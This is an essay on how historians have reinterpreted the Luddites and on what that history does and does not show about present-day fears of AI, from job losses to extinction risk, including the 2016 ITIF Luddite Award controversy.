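Somebody calling himself "An Old Weaver" had set out the reasoning behind this in a Manchester handbill of March 1812. He compared power looms to a new bridge over the Thames, which saved thousands of people time and money, and only the ferrymen rioted. Cheaper weaving, he argued, would sell more cloth and so create more work for spinners, weavers and everyone else.

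Victorian writers who admired the early factory owners kept this version of the story but exaggerated the size of the riots and the bravery of the owners. According to Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, the Luddites had frightened manufacturers so badly that people who oppose new technology are still called Luddites. By the middle of the twentieth century, the word no longer implied breaking machines. In his 1959 lecture *The Two Cultures*, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites" because they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution.

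### "Collective bargaining by riot"

Specialists took a similar view. Hobsbawm began his 1952 essay by citing a history, published only two years earlier, that called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie" (a Jacquerie is a peasant revolt). He replied that for more than a century, breaking machines had been a normal way to put pressure on employers, and he called it "collective bargaining by riot".

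His explanation is practical. The law banned trade unions, and knitters worked in ones and twos in scattered villages with no strike fund. If some of them stopped work, the hosier could find others to use the frames, unless the frames were broken. The town clerk of Nottingham wrote in 1814 that hosiers controlled their workmen by renting them frames, and that destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce the hosiers. In other disputes workers burned hayricks or cut up cloth, depending on what would hurt the employer most. These tactics sometimes worked, as when Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable rise.

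Hobsbawm accepted that other workers, such as the croppers, fought machines because the machines would replace them. But he found this resistance weaker and more selective than in the legend. Printers put up little resistance to power presses, and miners put up none to blasting, because neither group lost its position. Many small masters and farmers disliked the new machines too. He went too far when he wrote that the Midland attacks of 1811–12 were not directed against new machinery at all. The knitters were certainly bargaining over wages, but the magistrate's letter and their own declaration show that they also targeted particular kinds of frame.

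Eleven years later E. P. Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, set out to rescue the Luddite cropper and the handloom weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Thompson conceded that their trades may have been dying and their plots foolhardy, but he objected to historians who remember only the winners. The Luddites had to live through the change, and he thought their aims made sense given what they knew. In his account they were defending an older order, in which law and custom set wages and apprenticeships, while Parliament was dismantling it. The government was open about this. In a speech that The Victorian Web quotes, Lord Liverpool, who became prime minister in June 1812, said that the legislature should "leave everything to find its own level".

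Brian Merchant, an American technology journalist, brought this view to a much wider public with *Blood in the Machine* (2023), which tells the story partly through the life of George Mellor. Merchant presents the Luddites as people who understood technology well and rebelled against the way factory owners used it. He draws on the work of historians such as Thompson, and is open about his sympathies and the parallels he sees with today's technology companies.

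### What happened to their wages

Hobsbawm and Thompson showed that the Luddites had reasons for what they did. Economists have since asked whether the Luddites were right that machines would make them poorer, and the best figures are for cotton.

Lauderdale's theory had worked once. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300 hours. Hand spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn created so much demand for weaving that many of them became weavers. For about twenty years weavers did very well. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe what happened next.

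| Cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver's weekly pay, in old pence (240 to the pound) | 240 | 99 |
| Factory worker's weekly pay, in old pence | 121 | 124 |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |

By 1830 a handloom weaver earned 75 pence a week. Weavers' pay had fallen even after accounting for prices. A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's pay would buy, and the average across the four fell from 281 pounds in weight around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. The weavers had asked for help and may have exaggerated, but witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts. Acemoglu and Johnson call the collapse "incontrovertible".

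It is less clear how much of the weavers' ruin the power loom caused. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, against 212,000 handloom weavers, and in the previous decade a power loom had worked hardly faster than a handloom. So few machines cannot have caused most of the damage in the Luddites' own years. War and the flood of new weavers into an easy trade must have caused a good deal of it, and Thompson himself thought that wage-cutting had ruined the weavers before the power loom became a serious rival. The rioters at Middleton attacked power looms ten years before the machines did them the most harm. By the mid-1820s, one boy with two power looms could do up to fifteen times the work of a weaver at home.

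In Britain as a whole, wages lagged far behind output. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent. Allen's figures support both sides. Machines did make workers much better off in the end, but somebody who was 20 in 1812 would have been nearly 50 before those gains began.

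David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying that it could. Stone Center (2026) says he changed his mind because he had seen the weavers' decline at first hand. Acemoglu and Johnson say only that this is likely, and they note that the economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks Ricardo still expected workers to gain in the long run.

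They explain how output can rise without wages rising by distinguishing what workers produce on average from what one more worker would add. Suppose ten weavers each make one piece of cloth a day. A factory then installs looms that make 20 pieces a day and need only two people to watch them. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but a third person would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to bid up wages. Workers as a whole gain only if the cheaper cloth creates enough jobs elsewhere, as it did after the spinning machines, or if technology creates new kinds of work, which happened on a large scale only after about 1850. Their gains also depend on whether they can bargain, and in 1812 fewer than one man in ten could vote.

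In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey similarly distinguished technologies that replace workers from those that help them do more. He concluded that the Luddites had judged their own interests correctly. Rulers in earlier centuries had often blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared unrest. Frey argues that Britain industrialised first partly because its government sided with inventors and sent in troops. His argument is uncomfortable for both camps because it implies that the Luddites had good reason to resist and that their descendants are richer because they failed.

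### Objections to the new view

Few historians now think the Luddites hated machinery as such, and hardly anyone disputes that the handloom weavers suffered. There is less agreement about how workers in general fared. Acemoglu and Johnson list four estimates of real wage growth across the economy between 1770 and 1833, ranging from 8 to 40 per cent depending on the wage and price series. In 1949 the economic historian T. S. Ashton guessed that more workers had gained than lost. Even Thompson accepted that most people were slightly better off in 1840 than 50 years before, though he thought longer hours and insecurity had made their lives worse.

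Another objection is that the Luddites were protecting a privilege. Apprenticeship rules keep up pay inside a trade by shutting others out, and the people who worked the new machines were often women or men who had never had the chance of an apprenticeship. They lost their living when a frame was broken or its owner moved it to safety. Not all buyers of cheap stockings were rich, either. The Old Weaver asked what right a few people had to complain when nearly everybody else benefited. The knitters answered that the cheap stockings were a fraud on the buyer, which was a fair complaint about bad work but not about a machine that did the job well.

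The phrase "collective bargaining" can also make the violence sound milder than it was. Nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a Luddite, which Hobsbawm took as a sign of sympathy, but some of that silence must have come from fear. A notice of December 1811, in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, promised death to informers and to any constable who made enquiries. In Huddersfield the following summer, Luddites shot a parish clerk they suspected of betraying them, according to a letter summarised in *William Keeling, Huddersfield, to Samuel Whitbread II*.

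Because of that secrecy, historians have poor evidence, especially on whether the Luddites were planning a revolution. Thompson thought that some in the north were close to it. Malcolm Thomis, who published a history of the movement in 1970, thought their aims were almost entirely about work and wages. Much of the evidence for a plot comes from informers, who had their own reasons to talk. *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, on the Marxists Internet Archive, includes one informer who visited a man near Barnsley about a debt and reported that the man offered to show him a Luddite. Navickas objects to fitting the movement into any single story, whether about class or the development of democracy, because the causes varied so much from place to place.

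Navickas also shows how far fear of the Luddites exceeded what they did. In July 1812 Earl Fitzwilliam, the government's chief representative in the West Riding, wrote in *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812* that the country was "not in that alarming state it has been supposed to be". That spring, farmers near Wakefield had heard a rumour that the Luddites would attack threshing machines next, and many took theirs apart. Matthew Tomlinson, whose diary Navickas found, thought his neighbours foolish and kept his machine running, though he sat up until one in the morning with a loaded gun to guard his corn. Nobody touched it, but two weeks later somebody set fire to a barn about six miles away with a threshing machine inside.

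## What Luddite history does to the comparison with AI fears

On 19 January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had warned that AI could doom humanity. They beat nine other nominees in an online poll with 27 per cent of the vote (ITIF, 2016). The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) names Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates among the coalition. Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat", according to Silicon UK.

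The other nominees included campaigners against genetically modified food, states that restricted number-plate readers, governments that protected taxi drivers from ride-sharing apps, and the American paper industry, which opposed electronic labels. The taxi drivers and paper makers were defending their livelihoods, as the framework knitters had done, but Hawking was not. The previous year's award had gone to four states that stopped Tesla, which Musk runs, from selling cars directly to buyers, so Musk was treated as a victim of Luddites one year and as a Luddite the next.

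ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that talk of doomsday would frighten legislators and could dry up funding for AI research. The main reply, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015), appeared on Christmas Eve, while people were still voting on the awards. Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Tegmark pointed out that AI was receiving more investment than ever before. They wrote that if Gates, Musk and Alan Turing were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning." Gizmodo objected that the supposed alarmists had asked for oversight so that society would benefit from AI, and ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the awards "dumb".

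When Atkinson announced the result, he conceded that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, but said they had given "aid and comfort" to people who were. He was now objecting to the effect of their warnings, which he predicted poorly, since funding for AI research continued. Russell and Tegmark's reply is also partly out of date, because it said their movement did not aim to slow AI research, and in 2023 Tegmark's own institute called for a six-month pause.

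Neither side questioned the usual picture of the Luddites. ITIF (2015) described Ned Ludd as a real man who led a movement to destroy looms, and the scientists answered that they were nothing like him.

### The insult since 2025

People still call those who worry about AI Luddites. Luce (2026), a newspaper columnist, complained in May that anyone who questioned Silicon Valley's haste was now dismissed as "a Luddite who might as well be on China’s team". George Pitcher made the charge himself that year, when he found "Luddism" in the alarm about AI. *Learning from the Luddites*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a variant for advocates of AI safety, "Yuddites", after Eliezer Yudkowsky. In June, the American broadcaster NPR explained the word "Luddite" in an article illustrated with a photograph of a protest outside OpenAI for a pause in AI development. *Get with the times* (Bowman,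 2026), as the article is titled, notes that people often use the word for technophobes and "digital dinosaurs".

The everyday meaning of "Luddite", someone who is bad with technology, fits AI researchers worst of all. In *The Ghost of Ned Ludd Would Like a Word* (Thomas, 2026), Ludd's ghost grumbles about people who joke that their grandfather is a Luddite because he can't make a video call.

### What the new history changes

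Using "Luddite" as an insult implies that the Luddites misunderstood the machines and that events proved them wrong. According to ITIF (2015), Atkinson said the award was for cases where "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology" held back progress. But the knitters worked with machines every day, and handloom weavers' weekly pay fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Power looms caused only part of that fall, but a weaver who expected to lose from the factory system still understood his own interests quite well.

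The Lord Chancellor and the judge at York, who called the fear a mistake or a delusion, did not depend on a weaver's wages. In the podcast interview *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the journalist Brian Merchant says the insult suited the government and the factory owners because it let them dismiss their opponents as foolish. They may well have believed it too. Either way, people who gain from a machine can call the fear of it irrational even when the frightened people are right about who will be harmed.

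Luddite history weakens the argument that fear of AI is misplaced because a long list of past technology panics came to nothing. Suppose the Luddites were one of 20 false alarms on such a list. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the next alarm a 1 in 22 chance of being true. If a critic accepts that the Luddites were right about their wages and counts them as a true alarm, the chance doubles to 2 in 22, or about 9 per cent. Neither figure is a good estimate for AI, because whether the Luddites were right or wrong about weavers' pay is hardly evidence about extinction.

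### What it does not change

The Luddites feared for their livelihoods, so they were much more like people who worry about their jobs today than people who fear an AI catastrophe.

| | Luddites | Workers who fear AI | People who fear an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they could lose | Pay, trade and standing | Jobs, pay and satisfaction in their work | Everyone's life, or human control for good |
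| Has the harm begun? | It had for the knitters; power looms hurt weavers mostly later | Yes, for some illustrators, translators and copywriters | No |
| Who would gain | Employers, buyers of cheap cloth, later generations | Employers, customers, perhaps later generations | Nobody, if it happened |

A knitter in 1812 could point to the wide frame and the smaller wage. Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers about AI, and illustrators and copywriters among them can similarly point to lost commissions, though he admits that the people who write to him are partly self-selected. Researchers who fear extinction may be right, but they can't speak as witnesses to the harm, as the knitters could. They have to rely on arguments and on tests of systems that have not killed anyone.

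Even if the original Luddites were judged unfairly, the people called Luddites today aren't necessarily right. ITIF's 2015 list also included the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food. Historical research on the Luddites in Nottinghamshire can't show whether modified crops or AI are dangerous.

### "Later generations gained"

A techno-optimist can accept the new history and still use it to argue against fears of AI. Machines ruined the weavers, but the weavers' great-grandchildren were far richer than they would have been without machines. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 David George of Andreessen Horowitz dismissed the idea of an AI "job apocalypse" as "bad economics and worse history".

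Jon Bateman pressed Merchant on this in an interview. Bateman could imagine a world where regulators had never allowed Uber, but could hardly imagine one where people still made textiles at home. He also loved his local co-operative grocery, which pays its staff well, but had just told his wife that they could no longer afford to shop there. Merchant conceded that conditions had improved since the first industrial revolution, but gave much of the credit to unions and to limits on child labour and working hours.

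The optimist's reply is strong on wages, although one generation bears the losses and a later one gets the gains. It works because people survived the harm and their descendants benefited, so it doesn't extend to human extinction, which would leave no descendants.

The prospect of enormous gains for later generations is a reason for caution, even if an optimist sees AI as a good gamble because extinction is unlikely. Suppose AI's benefits would last for 100 generations. Delaying them by one generation loses about a hundredth of the total, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one percentage point. The more generations would benefit, the smaller the reduction in risk needs to be. As with the lives that might be lost because of a delay, the answer depends on how far delay would lower the risk, which we can't learn from the history of looms.

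Too much caution can do great harm as well. Carl Benedikt Frey found that rulers often blocked machines that replaced workers, which left many generations poorer. But people eventually got the machines, so the mistake was not permanent.

The reply is also weak against fears of a catastrophe that people survive. The weavers' descendants gained partly because employers needed them for new kinds of work, and because they could eventually strike and vote. Jabberwocking's *Please God, no more about the Luddites* argues that an AI able to do all work would cause mass unemployment by leaving people almost nothing to do. If people had also lost control of their governments to AI, they would have no obvious way to claim a share of the wealth.

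### People who call themselves Luddites

Some writers now call themselves Luddites. They include Merchant, the media scholar Gavin Mueller, who published *Breaking Things at Work* in 2021, and Jathan Sadowski of Monash University, who published *The Mechanic and the Luddite* in 2025. They tend to dismiss talk of extinction or leave it out, though researchers worried about that risk might expect them to be allies because all three are hostile to the AI companies.

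Merchant told Current Affairs in *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024) that Luddism means "questioning who machinery serves". He points out that the wide knitting frame was no great technical advance, but hosiers could still use it to undercut skilled knitters. He thinks AI's power likewise matters less than what managers can do with it, including using it as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted. Someone who takes this lesson from the Luddites will naturally suspect that claims about superhuman machines are sales talk.

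Merchant made that accusation in *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), a column published the week of the pause letter. He drew on the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s bought automation largely because they feared competitors would get it first. Merchant thought talk of an apocalypse would sell AI to companies in the same way, while drawing attention away from copywriters, coders and artists whose work was losing value. He told readers to "be nervous for the right reasons". Like other versions of the advertising charge, his argument doesn't test whether the danger is real. Nielsen, in *Book Notes*, took a similar lesson from Merchant's history of the Luddites. He wrote that he worries about AI concentrating wealth and power, not about it subjugating humanity.

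In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, Gavin Mueller calls the idea that technology develops by itself an "ideology" that benefits company owners by making their decisions look inevitable. He expects "a worse version of what we have now" for people who work for a living, rather than dystopia or utopia. A story about machines that escape everybody's control can easily sound like the ideology he objects to.

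Sadowski describes AI as the latest attempt to build a "perpetual value machine", which would make endless profit without workers. In *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism* (Hendrix, 2025), he mocks the industry's promise of a "techno cyber God". He also says that people have disparaged the Luddites for 200 years as "ignorant technophobes", when in fact they targeted machines whose owners treated workers badly. This sympathetic account also simplifies the Luddites somewhat. It fits much of what happened in Nottinghamshire, but the Yorkshire croppers attacked shearing frames because the machines did their work, regardless of how the owner behaved.

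Luddite history suits labour politics because it involves owners and workers with something to bargain over. Merchant's favourite remedy is a union contract. His example is the PEN Guild, a journalists' union whose contract requires managers to give notice before they introduce AI that seriously affects members' work. Extinction, by contrast, would kill the owners as well as the workers. A company owned by its workers might be under less pressure to race, but it could still train a system with aims that nobody intended, and a contract would not bind that system.

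The two groups can also want opposite policies. Gavin Mueller calls open-source software "a Luddite technology" because it lets programmers work without depending on big companies. Some concerned researchers oppose the free release of the most capable AI models because nobody can recall a copy once people have downloaded it. The groups are closer on other policies. Under its former chair Lina Khan, the Federal Trade Commission made companies delete algorithms built on illegally obtained data, which Sadowski counts as Luddism. The power to order such deletions could also be useful to people who fear a dangerous model.

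People on the left can worry both about whom AI serves and about whether it will cause human extinction. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* introduces a long article for an American socialist magazine that takes extinction seriously while examining the economic forces behind AI. It begins with influential people who would accept AI replacing humanity, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who said that "we should not resist succession." If some of the people building AI don't mind whether it serves humans, asking whom it serves also raises the fear of extinction.

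### How concerned researchers use the case

Most researchers worried about AI have avoided the Luddite label. Olle Häggström recalled that many kept quiet about slowing AI because they were afraid of sounding like Luddites. Others reject the comparison. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger and like-minded activists believe superintelligence would be more than another technological upheaval. If they are right, the weavers' losses and their descendants' gains are not much of a guide to its effects.

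A few people who worry about AI catastrophe find the Luddites' politics useful, even if they don't accept self-described Luddites' conclusions. *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety* discusses a book by Cory Doctorow, who asks of any new technology who it serves and who is subjected to it. The post praises the book's account of who controls AI today, but objects to using it as evidence that catastrophic risk is imaginary.

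*Learning from the Luddites* draws practical lessons, mainly for workers whose jobs AI threatens. The post argues that the Luddites organised too late, after machines had weakened their bargaining position, and that the government treated them more harshly because Britain was competing with France. It predicts that rivalry between the United States and China will have a similar effect. Its advice to act before losing leverage also fits the fear of losing control of AI quite well, because researchers with that fear expect powerful systems to become harder to correct.

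Another lesson drawn from the Luddites, that movements need several attempts, doesn't apply well to the fear of losing control of AI. The Luddites failed, but later workers learned from them and won legal trade unions. People trying to prevent an irreversible loss of control might not get a second attempt.
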